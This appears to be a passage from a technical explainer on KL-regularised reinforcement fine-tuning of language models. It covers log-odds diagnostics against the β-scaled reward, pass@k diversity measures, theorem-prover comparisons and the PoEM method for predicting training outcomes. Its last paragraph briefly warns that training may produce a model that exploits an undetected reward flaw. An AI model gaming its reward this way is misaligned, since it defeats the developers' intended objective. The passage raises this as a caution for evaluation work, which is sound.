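A single distance doesn't reveal what is wrong with a model. The odds between pairs of responses can, because training should change their logarithm by exactly (r − r′)/β. For the trained model in the example, the changes are as follows:

| Pair | Required change in log odds | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 1.72 |
| C over B | 2 | 2.86 |
| C over A | 3 | 4.59 |

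All three changes are about one and a half times too large, which suggests that the effective β is about 0.65. A developer can check a real model by plotting log(π/π0) against the reward for many real responses to the same prompt. The equation for the optimum in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) implies that, at the target, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. If the line is too steep, the reward has too strong an effect on the model. If the points are widely scattered, training has changed the responses' probabilities in ways the reward doesn't explain.

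If a model never gives C but produces A and B in the same ratio as the target, every comparison among its own samples will match the target, even though the model is 0.55 nats away from it. The test should therefore also include responses from the prior and high-scoring ones from best-of-N.

Pairs of answers with equal rewards are especially useful, because training should leave their relative odds unchanged. If the reward is a yes/no check, a developer can collect different correct answers from the prior and see whether the trained model still gives each of them a reasonable probability. If one has become much more likely and the others much less, the model is collapsing, even if its pass rate is rising.

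### Variety and results prompt by prompt

Losses of variety show up only when someone draws many responses to the same prompt. For tasks with a checker, one can draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one:

1 − (number of ways to choose k from the n − c failures) / (number of ways to choose k from all n)

If 8 of 256 answers are correct, for example, a single attempt succeeds 3% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 41% of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues calculated such success rates for their theorem provers and counted the proof commands and lemmas each model used. Models that drew on a wider range of lemmas tended to solve more problems within 256 attempts but fewer on the first attempt.

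They also compared the models problem by problem, calling a problem easy if at least 80% of attempts succeeded and hard if fewer than 20% did. GRPO without a KL penalty made many medium and hard problems easy, but some others that the prior had sometimes solved became unsolved. An average success rate hides these losses because the gains are larger. With a strong KL penalty or a low α, fewer problems improved and only three became unsolved.

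The target never lowers a pass rate, so if a model no longer solves a problem after training, that is a sign that training missed the target or failed to generalise. It could also be bad luck, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

### Predicting a training run

Reweighting the prior's responses predicts how the target will behave, but a training run may not reach the target. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) try to predict what the run will actually produce, using models already trained from the same prior on other rewards.

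If each of these models has reached its target, its log-ratio, log(π/π0), equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose a new reward is 70% helpfulness and 30% brevity. The log-ratio of its target is then 0.7 times the helpfulness model's plus 0.3 times the brevity model's, plus a constant for each prompt. If the mixture is unknown, PoEM estimates it by scoring a small set of responses with the new reward and fitting those scores to the existing models' log-ratios. It then generates text by mixing the models' log-probabilities for each next token. This only approximates the right distribution over whole responses, because the exact next-token rule requires soft values.

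The predictions were good when the new reward was a mixture of old ones. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single existing model could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. With models trained by DPO, PoEM roughly matched the trained model's reward but often not its behaviour, and it was closer to the trained model than the prior was in only 13 of 32 cases.

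Predicting the trained model is harder when the new reward isn't a mixture of old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues first measure how well the existing log-ratios explain the new reward on responses they did not use for fitting. In tests on 50 rewards, they counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained model than the prior was. When the log-ratios explained the new reward well, 3 of 23 predictions failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. In the most practical test, they used models trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on one with 8 billion parameters. PoEM matched the reward gain and came closer to the trained model than a second training run did.

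Most of these experiments used language models with only 0.6 billion parameters. PoEM also inherits the faults of the models it combines, so a successful prediction doesn't show that training will reach the target. Hamidieh and colleagues also haven't tested whether it can predict rare failures. If a new reward has a flaw that none of the scored responses reveals, PoEM may predict a well-behaved model while training produces one that exploits the flaw.
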